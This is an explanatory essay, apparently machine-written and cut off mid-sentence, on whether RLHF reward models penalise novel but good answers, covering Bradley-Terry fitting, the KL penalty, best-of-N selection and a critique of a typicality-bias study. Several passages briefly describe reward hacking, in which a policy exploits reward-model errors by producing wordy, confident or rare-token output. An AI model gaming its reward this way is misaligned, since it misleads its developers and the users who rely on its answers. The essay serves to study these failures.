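# Novelty penalisation by learned reward models in language-model training

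## Reward models, and what it would mean for one to penalise novelty

A reward model is a neural network that takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, meant to represent how good the answer is. Companies that build chatbots use these numbers to train language models, the networks behind the chatbots. A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a vast body of text, which makes it fluent but not especially useful. Developers then train it further so that its answers score well, a procedure known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Nobody can write down a formula for a helpful reply or a good story, so the reward model learns an approximate one from past judgements.

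Because a reward model learns from past judgements, it may score a good answer too low if the answer resembles nothing in its training data. Training would then steer the language model away from such answers, and users would see fewer unexpected proofs and fewer odd but good stories. Whether this happens is an empirical question, but it is hard to settle because several different things can make a trained model's answers conventional.

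### Building a reward model

The process starts with a prompt and two or more answers to it, usually sampled from a language model. People then mark which answer is better, and the labelled answers are the preference data. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which developers write guidelines about qualities such as helpfulness and honesty, and crowdworkers interpret them. Labellers for InstructGPT, an early RLHF model from OpenAI, ranked four to nine answers per prompt, and ranking nine answers produces 36 pairs. A language model can also compare the answers, which is cheaper.

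For the network itself, developers normally take an existing language model and attach a small output layer that turns its internal state at the last token into one number. They fit it with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical account of paired comparisons from 1952. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the derivation. Each answer has a hidden strength, people's choices are a noisy reflection of those strengths, and the probability that answer a beats answer b depends only on the gap between their scores:

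P(a beats b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose a student asks why the first n odd numbers add up to n². Answer a is the usual textbook proof, by induction. Answer b is a picture of a square of dots divided into L-shaped layers of 1, 3, 5 and so on. Both are correct. Say the reward model gives the induction proof 2.0 and the picture 0.5. The gap is 1.5, and sigmoid(1.5) is about 0.82, so the model predicts that people would pick the induction proof about 82% of the time.

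The training loss for one comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's choice. The loss is 0.20 if the annotator picked induction and 1.70 if they picked the picture. In the second case, the correction to the score gap is about four and a half times as large. Training repeats this over the whole dataset, often in a single pass to avoid overfitting.

The prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding 10 to both scores leaves the prediction at 82%, so a raw score of 2.0 means nothing by itself, and any claim that a reward model penalises an answer needs a second answer for comparison. The formula also determines the correct difference, which is zero if people split evenly between the two proofs. The loss involves only answers in the preference data, so the score of any other answer depends on how the network generalises.

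### How the score shapes the answers

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N, which requires no further training. The system samples N answers from the language model, scores them all and returns the one with the highest score. It can therefore only return answers the language model already produces. Suppose half of all draws give the induction proof, one in twenty gives the picture, and the scores are those above. Sixteen draws will include the picture 56% of the time, but the system will almost never return it, because the chance that none of the sixteen gives the induction proof is 1 in 65,536.

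The other main use is reinforcement learning. The language model in training (the policy) generates answers, and an algorithm adjusts it so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Left alone, this goes wrong. The reward is a proxy, at best correlated with how well the chatbot serves its users, and Lambert describes the typical course of over-optimisation: the score keeps climbing while real quality peaks and then falls, since the policy can gain score by exploiting errors in the reward (reward hacking). Developers therefore charge the policy for moving away from the reference model, the model from which training started. They maximise

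average r(y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π(y) is the policy's probability of giving answer y, and π_ref(y) is the reference model's. The KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence term is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over answers sampled from the policy. It is zero when the two models give the same probabilities and grows as those probabilities diverge. The weight β sets how strongly training penalises that divergence.

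This objective has an exact solution, and *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives it in a few lines. Add a multiplier λ for the constraint that probabilities sum to one, then set the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero. That gives r(y) − β(log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + 1) + λ = 0. Solving for π(y):

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

So the best possible policy is the reference model reweighted by an exponential of the reward. An answer that the reference model would never give still has probability zero. For any two other answers, the ratio of their probabilities is their ratio under the reference model times exp(gap/β), where the gap is the difference in their rewards.

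In the example of the two proofs, the reference model produces the induction proof ten times as often as the picture. If both get the same reward, the optimal policy keeps that ratio, whatever the value of β. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) stress in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning Is Designed to Mode Collapse* that, with equal rewards, the objective never raises a rarer good answer relative to a more common one. With β at 0.5, the reward gap of 1.5 multiplies the ratio by e³, or about 20, which makes it about 200 to one. The factor of 10 comes from the reference model and the factor of 20 from the reward model. For the two proofs to be equally likely, the picture would have to outscore the induction proof by β times log 10, or about 1.15.

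Weaker penalties magnify small errors in the reward. GX-Chen and colleagues consider two answers that start out equally likely, with β set to 0.001, a value they describe as commonly used. At the optimum, a reward gap of just 0.1 makes the higher-scoring answer more than 10^43 times as probable as the other. A finite training run may not get anywhere near that optimum, but training pushes the model towards it, so a slight bias in a reward model could matter a good deal.

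Best-of-N is related to the same procedure. *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space* (2025) cites a proof that it approaches the KL-penalised objective asymptotically. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) treats it as an approximation to the most probable answer under the reweighted distribution, with N corresponding to the strength of the penalty. In practice, best-of-N stays closer to the reference model than reinforcement learning does.

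### Other sources of reward

The model described so far outputs one number and is called a scalar reward model. This is the standard kind, but others exist, and they depend on past examples to different degrees.

A generative reward model writes a critique of the answer, often ending in a verdict or a mark. Some designs produce a score and a critique together. An LLM judge does the same job using a general language model and a prompt, and the model is not necessarily trained on preference data. The judging prompt for MT-Bench, a chatbot test, lists creativity among the factors to consider, along with helpfulness, accuracy and others. Such prompts explicitly instruct the judge to credit originality, an instruction scalar models don't receive, but the judge's verdicts may not follow it. According to Lambert, judges have tended to score lower than trained scalar models on benchmarks for reward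 models.

Checkers such as compilers, unit tests and formal proof verifiers work differently, by running the program or following the steps of the proof. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of the field, classes these as automated feedback, along with the simple accuracy and format rules used in training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. A proof verifier doesn't compare a proof with admired examples, so it gives the induction argument and a properly formalised version of the dot picture the same mark. But a test suite covers only what its author thought of, and a rule that matches final answers can reject a correct one in an unexpected format. More importantly, nobody has a checker for short stories.

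Reward models also differ in what they score. An outcome reward model learns to predict whether a solution ends in the right answer, while a process reward model scores each step of the reasoning, so an unfamiliar step can receive a low score even when it leads to a correct result. Some methods, such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), train the policy directly on the preference data, without a separate reward model. Christian and colleagues note that DPO captures equivalent preference relationships from the data, so omitting the reward model does not remove whatever bias the data contain.

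### Novelty, typicality, diversity and creativity

Randomly shuffling the words of a decent paragraph produces text that is unlike anything in the preference data and that a language model could hardly have predicted. Twenty such shuffles also differ from one another, but none is worth reading. A set of texts can therefore be unlike the preference data, hard to predict and diverse without being good, although people tend to conflate these four properties.

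Novelty is how far an answer lies from some body of earlier examples. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023) makes a similar point about people, separating what is new to its creator from what is new in history, so that Newton's calculus counts as creative whether or not Leibniz developed it first. For language models, *GENIE* (2026), which proposes a measure of novelty apart from value, lists the reference points used in earlier work: the pretraining corpus, other models' responses, human responses, and the model's own responses. The list does not include the preference data behind a reward model, which is the relevant body here because an answer can be common on the web and still unlike anything annotators compared.

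Typicality is how predictable a text is to a language model, measured by its average log-probability per token:

typicality(y) = (1/T) · Σ log p(y_t | prompt and earlier tokens)

T is the number of tokens, and dividing by it stops long answers from looking improbable just because they are long. *One Bias After Another* (2026) divides by bytes instead, then subtracts the average over a panel of other models to isolate text that is especially probable under one particular model. Typical text is often less novel, but a bland memo on a subject missing from the preference data is both typical and novel.

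Diversity is a property of a set of answers, not of a single answer. *CreativityPrism* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates how it differs from novelty with two imaginary models. One writes many distinct but unoriginal responses, while the other repeats one highly novel response. Across the 17 real models scored in the paper, the novelty measures often correlated weakly or even negatively with the other measures.

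The standard definition of creativity in psychology is novelty together with value. Novelty can occur without value, as Kant recognised when he wrote of "original nonsense". Some philosophers reject the value condition (the stock counterexample is an ingenious instrument of torture), but that dispute matters little for reward models, where the important thing is to keep novelty and value separate.

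Papers use "novelty" to mean different things, so it helps to check what a "novelty" score measures. *String Seed of Thought* (2025) describes NoveltyBench as counting how many functionally different answers a model gives to one prompt, which is diversity. *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* (2025) uses the word for originality and quality combined, which is closer to creativity.

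*Death of the Novel(ty)* (Saakyan, Kim and colleagues, 2025) measured how far novelty and value separate in real prose. In the study, 26 professional writers read short passages of fiction, some by people and some by language models, and rated whether individual expressions made sense, fitted the context and seemed original. The researchers then computed how rare each expression's word sequences were in a corpus of trillions of tokens. The odds of an expression being rated creative roughly doubled with each standard deviation of rarity. Yet about 91% of ratings in the rarest quarter did not mark the expression as creative, and a quarter of the creative expressions were less surprising than average. For example, one writer singled out "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers" for its effect in the passage, although its word sequences are very ordinary.

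### What counts as a novelty penalty, and why it is hard to test

A reward model has a novelty penalty if, across many pairs of answers with equal true quality, it gives the more novel answer a lower score on average. Typicality bias is the parallel notion of a higher score for the more predictable of two equally good answers.

A low score for the scrambled paragraph is not a novelty penalty, because the paragraph is bad and so fails the condition of equal quality. Unreliable scores for unfamiliar answers are not enough either. If the dot picture scores 1.5 too low and the next strange proof scores 1.5 too high, the reward model is noisy, which causes other problems, but it is not biased against novelty. A policy that keeps giving the induction proof ten times as often as the picture may have had a perfect reward, since the objective preserves that ratio by itself. Counting how often the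 picture appears after training therefore cannot settle whether the reward model scored it too low.

"True quality" is the difficult part of the definition, because it has to be measured without the reward model under suspicion or a closely related one. *Evaluating LLM Creativity through Long-Tail Performance* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) defines creativity as novelty times quality and examines how good models' answers are on the most novel portion of a benchmark. It finds that most methods for promoting creativity raise novelty without consistently raising quality there. For maths and factual questions, the paper measures quality by matching the final answer to a known one, but for writing it uses the score of a reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2. If that reward model penalises novelty, some of the apparent shortfall in quality in the writing results is an artefact of the measurement.

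Wang and colleagues compare their rankings of models with a public leaderboard where users vote on creative writing, and the two agree better on the more novel subsets. This is decent evidence that the scores carry information about unusual text. But the comparison would not reveal a uniform penalty, because lowering every model's score by the same amount would not change the ranking.

A cleaner approach is to change one feature and hold the rest constant. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) does this for traits such as length and jargon. It alters an answer, for instance by padding it with redundant phrases, and compares the preference model's choice between the two versions with that of the human majority. The two choices conflicted in 39.4% of evaluations. Novelty is much harder to isolate than padding, because a new idea for a plot or a proof changes the substance of the answer and is likely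 to change its quality too.

Another approach is to compare reward models with each other. *RewardBench 2* (2025), in a test for favouritism towards particular language models, notes that it cannot control for the quality of the answers, so it compares how different reward models score the same ones. Because the answers are the same, the comparison can show whether one reward model favours a language model more than other reward models do. It cannot show which reward model is right, or detect a bias that all of them share.

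Sampling is another confound. The usual way to get unusual text from a language model is to raise the temperature, which makes improbable tokens more likely, but raising it too far makes the text incoherent. Even at ordinary settings, Saakyan and colleagues found that rarer expressions fitted their context less well in passages by two open models, OLMo and OLMo-2. They found no such relation in human fiction. Both models are far behind current ones, so the size of the effect may have changed. Where the effect holds, a reward model may be right to give lower scores to a language model's stranger answers, but could be wrong to do the same with a person's.

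That leaves measuring quality independently of the reward model, with a checker where one exists, expert readers where none does, and in science, eventually, the result of the experiment. Expert readers are the least reliable of the three. Some work on helpfulness ratings argues that annotators favour typical text over less typical text of equal quality. If they do, a reward model can agree with them perfectly and still penalise novelty.

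## How a reward fitted to past examples can reject a good new answer

The proof by dots could be as good as the proof by induction and still almost disappear from a model's answers during training. Annotators may have given such pictures low ratings, and the reward model learned their preference correctly. Annotators may never have seen one, and the reward model extrapolated too low a score. Or the score may have been right, but the KL penalty discouraged the proof because the reference model rarely produces it. These causes look the same in the model's answers but need different fixes. Collecting more labels on picture proofs would correct a bad extrapolation, but it would reinforce a preference against pictures and have no effect on the KL penalty.

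### Labels that favour the familiar

Suppose the two proofs are equally good, but annotators pick induction 60% of the time because they recognise it at once, while the dot proof takes work to check. The Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the score gap reproduces that 60%, which requires a gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. A reward model with this gap fits its data accurately, yet it penalises the novel proof by 0.41. With β at 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds of choosing induction over the dot proof by 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58.

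More data of the same sort doesn't help. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, studied comparisons in which a judge picks the best of N sampled answers according to a hidden reward. They proved that, with unlimited data and a rejected answer drawn independently of the chosen one, the fitted Bradley-Terry reward ranks answers exactly as the hidden reward does. So if the hidden reward is true quality minus a small penalty for strangeness, the learned reward's ranking includes that penalty too.

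Accuracy on held-out comparisons won't expose a reward model's bias against good new answers. The same annotators labelled those comparisons, so a reward model without the bias would do worse on them.

### Scores for answers unlike the data

If the annotators are fair but the data contain no picture proofs, many reward functions can fit the comparisons equally well and still score a picture proof differently. Pukdee and colleagues measure this ambiguity with a quantity called connectivity. For two reward functions that the network could represent, they divide the average squared difference between the functions' score gaps on the training comparisons by the same average on the comparisons that matter in use. Connectivity is the smallest value this ratio can take over all such pairs. A value near zero means that two functions can match on everything the annotators judged and still score the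 picture proof differently. The paper's accuracy guarantee weakens as connectivity falls, and it assumes that every test answer had some chance of being sampled when developers built the dataset.

A common way of building preference data can make this worse. Developers often sample N answers and pair the best with one of the others. As N grows, more of the comparisons involve top answers, and fewer are between middling ones. In a synthetic experiment with 131,072 comparisons, reward models trained on data built with N = 2 were up to 10 percent more accurate than those trained with N = 8. This advantage did not appear with real prompts and answers from a Llama model. Pukdee and colleagues suggest that the real test set may not cover the range of possible answers evenly. Such a test set would also tend to miss errors on unusual answers.

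When a reward model has seen few examples like a new answer, it may score that answer too low or too high. According to *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026), reward models trained on the same data can behave very differently on inputs unlike that data. One model may underrate an unfamiliar answer while another trained on identical labels overrates it.

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) reports results for generative reward models and for implicit ones, which take their scores from a language model's own probabilities. After training on maths preferences, both kinds picked the better answer 97% to 98% of the time on similar material, but only 52% to 56% of the time in other domains, which is close to chance. For the generative models, the typical score gap between two answers also shrank from 1.72 standard deviations to 0.25, so they mostly failed to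 separate the answers, a milder error than confidently reversing them. This experiment changed the subject matter, and the drop could be smaller or larger for a different kind of shift, such as a strange proof of a familiar theorem.

The reward model learns from the starting policy's answers. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that the policy drifts further from those answers during reinforcement learning, so the reward model has to score answers increasingly unlike the ones it learned from.

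### One good answer among a hundred

Random error alone can lose a good new answer. Take 100 candidates, all unlike anything in the preference data. Ninety-nine are worthless, with true quality 0, and the reward model's scores for them err by a standard normal amount, so about one in 44 gets a score above 2. The remaining candidate is excellent. Its true quality is 2, and the reward model scores it correctly at 2. Best-of-100 returns it only if none of the other 99 scores higher. Each of them stays below 2 with probability 0.977, so the chance is

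0.977^99 ≈ 0.10

The other 90% of the time, the system returns a worthless answer with a score above 2. There is no bias against novelty here, since the average error is zero and the excellent answer's score is exactly right. The excellent answer loses because it has to beat the largest of 99 errors, which averages about 2.5. Against only nine rivals, it would win 81% of the time. Against all 99, its chance would rise from 10% to about 32% if its own score had the same standard normal error as the rest, because it usually loses without an error and a positive one can put it ahead.

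The 10% figure assumes that the errors are independent. If all 99 worthless answers shared a single error, the excellent one would win 98% of the time. Real reward models presumably fall between these two cases, since similar answers tend to get similar scores.

Subtracting a uniform novelty penalty of half a point from all hundred scores in this pool would not change their ranking. The penalty matters when the pool also includes familiar answers, which are not penalised. It then keeps out bad new answers that the reward model scored too high, which is why some researchers add one deliberately, but it also keeps out excellent new answers.

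### Why overrated answers get noticed and underrated ones don't

Best-of-N and reinforcement learning both select for high scores, so users or evaluators see the answers that the reward model overrates and notice that they are bad. Nobody sees the answers it underrates, because both methods discard them.

Published accounts of reward hacking accordingly describe many overrated answers. Lambert mentions wordy, confident replies that help nobody, and policies that repeat rare tokens because a quirk of reward-model training gave those tokens high scores. Repeated rare tokens are very unfamiliar text, so extrapolation error can clearly favour unfamiliar answers.

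Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measured the damage on grade-school maths problems, where they could compare the selected answers with a key. As N grew, best-of-N accuracy rose to 79.3% and then fell to 71.5% at N = 512. They attribute the fall to atypical answers with undeservedly high scores, which become easier to find with more draws. In one of their examples, a long-winded wrong solution ranked near the top of a thousand candidates. On a different problem, a short correct solution came 976th. Without an answer key, nobody would have had a reason to look that far down the list. (That solution was quite conventional, so it is an underrated answer but not an underrated novelty.)

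A theorem by Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, seems to make underrating the lesser worry. Consider a reward model that simply accepts or rejects. If a share p of sampled answers is correct and the model wrongly accepts a share α of the incorrect ones, then even with unlimited draws and no wrongful rejections, the chance that best-of-N returns a correct answer cannot exceed

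p / (p + (1 − p)α)

If 1% of answers are correct and 5% of the wrong ones are accepted, at most 17% of accepted answers will be correct. Wrongful rejections alone only increase the number of draws needed before a correct answer is accepted, without limiting that percentage, so the paper advises developers to concentrate on wrongful acceptances.

The theorem gives less assurance about novel answers than it appears to, because it assumes that every correct answer has a fresh chance of acceptance each time it is drawn. A scalar reward model that rejects the dot picture once will reject it every time. The correct answers that still get through are the conventional ones, so accuracy could reach 100% even if the language model never produced the dot picture again.

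Wrongful rejections aren't rare. Agrawal and colleagues compare five models that judge individual reasoning steps. Four tend to accept wrong steps, which the paper's argument depends on, but the fifth, GenPRM-7B, rejected 48% of correct steps.

Routine monitoring mostly catches answers that the reward model overrates. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, recommends tracking several warning signs, including examples with unusually high reward but weak independent validation. To find underrated answers, developers would have to take answers that scored low and have someone competent grade them. Retraining the reward model on the policy's latest answers doesn't do this automatically. The new labels cover many overrated answers, which the policy now produces often, but few or none of the answers it has stopped producing, so a wrongly low score can persist.

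### What the KL penalty charges for a rare answer

Even with perfect scores, a rare answer can lose. Say the reference model gives one answer with probability 0.2 and another with probability 0.00001, and β is 0.1. The common answer starts out 20,000 times as likely. For the two to be equally likely under the optimal policy, the rare one needs a reward advantage of

0.1 × ln(20,000) ≈ 0.99

Many maths setups give 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so 0.99 is almost the entire difference between right and wrong. A correct answer this rare would end up only about as likely as a wrong answer with reference probability 0.2. It would stay 20,000 times less likely than a correct answer with reference probability 0.2, at any β.

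A lower β helps the good new answer overtake the common wrong one. At β = 0.01, it needs a reward advantage of only 0.1. GX-Chen and colleagues describe β as a knob for choosing between higher-scoring rare answers and lower-scoring common ones. In their toy example, the rare answer has a reward of 1.0 and a log-probability of −5.95 under the reference model, while the common answer has a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of −4.05. The rare answer becomes more likely than the common one once β drops below about 0.13.

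Long answers can face a much larger penalty because the KL term adds up over tokens. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) proves that when reasoning departs from the reference model at a constant fraction of its tokens, the penalty grows at least in proportion to its length. The paper presents this as a benefit because it discourages a degenerate strategy, but the same penalty applies to original reasoning. If each token of a 500-token argument is 10% less probable than its counterpart in a conventional one, the argument needs a reward about 5.3 higher to compensate at β = 0.1. That figure applies to one exact wording, and the penalty on the idea itself is smaller because the probabilities of its many possible phrasings add together.

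*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the reference model gives every answer some probability, so does the optimal policy, and concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse. This is correct if collapse means probabilities falling to zero. But an answer with a probability of 0.00001 has only about a 1% chance of appearing in a thousand draws. Reinforcement learning also can't reward that answer until the policy produces it, which takes 100,000 draws on average.

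The KL term penalises answers for being improbable under the reference model, not for being far from the preference data, so none of this is a novelty penalty.

### The Jacobian counterexample

In July 2026, mathematicians got an unprecedented answer about the Jacobian conjecture that they could check quickly. The conjecture concerns maps that use polynomials to send each point to another point. The Jacobian determinant describes how such a map stretches space around each point. If it is never zero, the map can be undone near any given point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is a non-zero constant, the map can also be undone everywhere by a single polynomial map.

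Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, found a counterexample in three dimensions with the AI model Claude Fable 5:

F(x, y, z) = ( (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy), y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy), 2x − 3x²y − x³z )

The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) explains how to check the counterexample in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*. The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map has no inverse because it sends the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). The conjecture is therefore false in three or more dimensions, though still open in two. A patient student can do the arithmetic by hand. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, checked the counterexample with the proof assistant Isabelle in an entry dated 20 July, the day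 of the announcement.

Tao thinks a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find the map. He notes that the determinant could have had 1,329 non-constant coefficients, all of which have to cancel, while a general polynomial of this degree in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust.

The public accounts of the discovery don't involve a reward model, so this is a thought experiment. Suppose a reward model fitted to expert opinion up to June 2026 were given this formula and the claim that it refutes the conjecture. The record would have counted against the claim. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* recounts a series of claimed proofs, two of them by the eminent mathematicians Beniamino Segre and Wolfgang Gröbner, that failed on subtle errors. Mathematicians had proved restricted cases, computations had confirmed the two-dimensional version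 up to degree 100, and nobody had produced a counterexample.

Experts had not ruled out a counterexample, though. The blog post *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026) describes asking Claude, a couple of days after one was discovered, what mathematicians had believed beforehand. Claude replied that they were divided and that no counterexample existed. This was a fair reading of the record before July, although a chatbot's reply is not a reward score.

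A low score would have been wrong for this formula, though reasonable given how earlier announcements had turned out. Nothing in past opinion about the conjecture could have singled out this map, but mathematicians already knew how to check it by computing a determinant and comparing two outputs. A generative reward model that worked through the calculation could have reached the right verdict regardless of past opinion. A scalar model must produce its score without writing out any steps, so it would be more likely to rely on the claim's resemblance to earlier failed ones.

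### What checkers change

A checker does the calculation every time, so it avoids biased labels and bad extrapolation. It doesn't change the KL penalty, however, and GX-Chen and colleagues list equal rewards for all correct answers among the common causes of collapse.

Pass-or-fail checking also gives no credit for getting close. Before July 2026, every attempt at a counterexample would have scored zero, including any that needed only one more good idea, so the reward could not have guided a search towards the answer.

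Many checkers also verify less than people assume. A rule that compares only final answers will pass a solution that reaches the right number through an invalid leap. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) found 175 such leaps in one model's solutions, and 50 after training with a reward model that graded the reasoning against a rubric. But this method reintroduces a learned judge, which might mark down a valid argument that doesn't follow the expected approach.

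People also want more from an answer than correctness. In Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, Akhil Mathew, the mathematician who suggested the problem to Alpöge, complains that the counterexample gives the "how" without the "why". Andrew Blumberg of Columbia University similarly says that mathematicians want to learn something from the answer. Tao wrote the post largely to supply an explanation that relies on fewer apparent miracles. A proof checker would give his derivation and the bare formula the same mark, so ranking them takes judgement. Stories and advice have no checker, so their rewards still come from people's judgements or from a model fitted to those judgements.

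## Helpfulness ratings: do annotators prefer typical text?

The 60% preference for the familiar induction proof was an invented number. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tried to measure annotators' real preference for familiar text. They argue that annotators favour predictable text even when it is no better, and that reward models learn this preference. They consider this a major reason why a chatbot asked five times for a joke about coffee tells the same one each time. Later work often treats the finding as established. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), for example, credits the paper with identifying a root cause of mode collapse.

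The association between predictability and ratings is well supported, but the evidence that it reflects a bias is weaker. The mathematics connecting the ratings to mode collapse also has a mismatch of units, which greatly overstates the effect for long answers.

### Why familiar text might get higher marks

The hypothesis comes from psychology. Robert Zajonc's 1968 work led to the idea of the mere-exposure effect, that people like something more because they have met it often. Zhang and colleagues also cite research on processing fluency by Rolf Reber, Adam Alter, Daniel Oppenheimer and others, suggesting that people tend to think material is truer and better when it is easy to take in. An annotator who has read a hundred explanations with the same opening would find the next one easy to read and might rate it a little higher.

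This makes a typicality bias plausible, but the mere-exposure effect depends on what a particular annotator has read, while the paper uses a language model trained on a vast body of text to measure familiarity. Legal boilerplate, for example, is highly predictable to such a model but may be unfamiliar to the annotator. A preference for fluent text is also partly justified, because a reader has good reason to call an explanation more helpful if it is easier to follow.

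In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on psychology to argue that people facing unfamiliar material often have no settled preference and form one on the spot from whatever considerations stand out. Ease of reading could be one of those considerations, and it might count for more when the answer is strange. However, their data concern values and harm, and they expect annotators to have stable preferences where one answer is clearly better. They propose checking whether annotators give the same verdict when asked again or asked differently. Such checks would catch arbitrary verdicts but would miss a steady typicality bias, because an annotator who always favours the familiar answer is consistent.

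### The regression on HelpSteer

For a given prompt, Zhang and colleagues model the reward for answer y as

r(y) = r_true(y) + α · log π_ref(y) + ε

Here r_true is the answer's real quality, and log π_ref is its log-probability under a base model, a language model trained only to predict text. The weight α measures typicality bias, with zero meaning no bias. The error term ε depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in comparisons between two answers to the same prompt.

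Estimating α requires a measure of quality separate from the overall rating, which NVIDIA's HelpSteer dataset provides. According to *Announcing HelpSteer*, the dataset contains around 10,000 prompts with four answers each, and Scale AI annotators rated every answer for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Zhang and colleagues took correctness as true quality and helpfulness as the reward. They collected 6,874 pairs of answers that had the same prompt and the same correctness rating, then fitted a Bradley-Terry regression to test whether the difference in average log-probability per token predicted which answer got the higher helpfulness rating.

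Annotators tended to prefer the more predictable answer. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5. Each had a standard error of about 0.07, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. An increase of one standard deviation in the predictability gap multiplied the odds of winning by 1.42 and 1.47 respectively, which means that an answer one standard deviation more predictable than its rival would win about 59% of the time. A second regression, which used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for differences in correctness, gave somewhat smaller values of α, 0.46 and 0.49.

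Even so, 1.42 may overstate the average effect. Four answers per prompt make six pairs, so 10,000 prompts yield up to 60,000 pairs, about twice as many as the larger regression used. Most of the missing pairs presumably had equal helpfulness ratings, since the regression predicts which answer was rated higher. If so, the estimate covers only pairs that annotators rated differently, and predictability would matter less across all pairs of equally correct answers, including ties.

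### Four more datasets

To see whether the pattern extended beyond HelpSteer, Zhang and colleagues sampled 2,500 pairs from each of four other preference datasets. They counted how often each of five base models assigned the preferred answer the higher likelihood. The results ranged from 51.6% to 61.7%, where 50% would mean no relation. The paper's text gives the range as 4 to 12 percentage points above chance, but two of the twenty figures in its chart, 52.4% and 51.6%, are lower. With 2,500 pairs, the sampling error is about two points either way, so the lowest figure is compatible with no effect.

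These datasets also differ in how much they show about people. Humans labelled OpenAI's TL;DR summaries and HelpSteer2, but GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback, and the Skywork dataset combines different kinds of labels. Mere exposure and processing fluency are theories about human minds, so GPT-4's choices cannot support them. A language model may favour predictable text for other reasons. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) describes earlier work in which LLM judges seemed to prefer their own writing but actually preferred any text they found easy to predict. A reward model trained on UltraFeedback would still learn any such preference from GPT-4's labels.

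More seriously, this test does not adjust for quality. If good answers are on average slightly more predictable than bad ones, even annotators who judged quality perfectly would choose the more predictable answer more than half the time. Zhang and colleagues explain that most of the four datasets lack separate ratings for correctness and helpfulness, so they could not repeat the regression they ran on HelpSteer. But HelpSteer2 has both ratings, so they could have repeated the matched test there.

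### What matching on correctness leaves out

Suppose two answers correctly explain why the first n odd numbers add up to n², but one contains a garbled sentence. A base model assigns the garbled answer a lower probability, and annotators rate it less helpful. Both answers could still get the same correctness rating, so the pair would count as evidence of typicality bias in the regression, even though the annotators preferred the other answer because it was clearer.

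*HelpSteer* (2023), the paper that introduced the dataset, reports that helpfulness ratings had a correlation of 0.85 with correctness and 0.63 with coherence. Coherence ratings averaged 3.30 out of 4 with a standard deviation of 0.77, so two equally correct answers can differ considerably in coherence. The published regressions adjust only for correctness. Adding the coherence ratings, which are in the same dataset, would show how far α falls.

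*HelpSteer2* (2024) reports that, in the successor dataset, the correlation between helpfulness and correctness rose to 0.94, while that between helpfulness and coherence fell to 0.50. In a matched test on that data, factors other than correctness would have less room to affect the ratings, so the lack of such a test is more regrettable.

Other data on human preferences point to the same confound. *DecipherPref* (2023) analysed which features of a summary people prefer. For Reddit posts, they most favoured summaries that matched the intent of the post, were unambiguous and were fluent. Summaries with these traits also tended to have better content, such as no invented facts. TL;DR also consists of judgements on summaries of Reddit posts, so a preference for likely text there could easily be a preference for fluent and accurate text.

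Matching answers on their correctness rating does not fully remove differences in correctness, because HelpSteer's scale has only five levels and two answers that both get a 3 can differ in how much they get right. *When are likely answers right?*, an ICML paper on language models, finds that more probable answers are often more likely to be correct, although this depends on the task, the model and how the answers are generated. Where this holds, predictability would partly reflect differences in correctness that the rating misses.

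The formula also implies that making text more predictable always raises its score. But *Is the Judge Its Twin?* cites evidence that the quality of generated text falls at both ends of the likelihood range, since the least likely text is incoherent and the most likely is dull or repetitive. If most of the HelpSteer answers are on the low-likelihood side of the quality peak, a straight line fitted to them would slope upwards even if the annotators had judged every answer on its merits. The line would then give no basis for predicting how annotators would rate a coherent answer that is surprising because it contains a new idea.

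Annotators may still have a typicality bias, since the coefficient of 0.57 could shrink a good deal under better controls and remain above zero. For now, it is best read as an upper estimate of the bias in this dataset, unless unpredictable answers have some unmeasured merit that hides a larger bias.

### From biased labels to a narrower model

To get from ratings to mode collapse, Zhang and colleagues substitute their reward into the optimal policy under the KL penalty, π* ∝ π_ref · exp(r/β). The typicality term contributes exp(α log π_ref / β), which is the same as π_ref raised to the power α/β. The prompt's error term is constant across answers and drops out when the probabilities are made to sum to one, leaving

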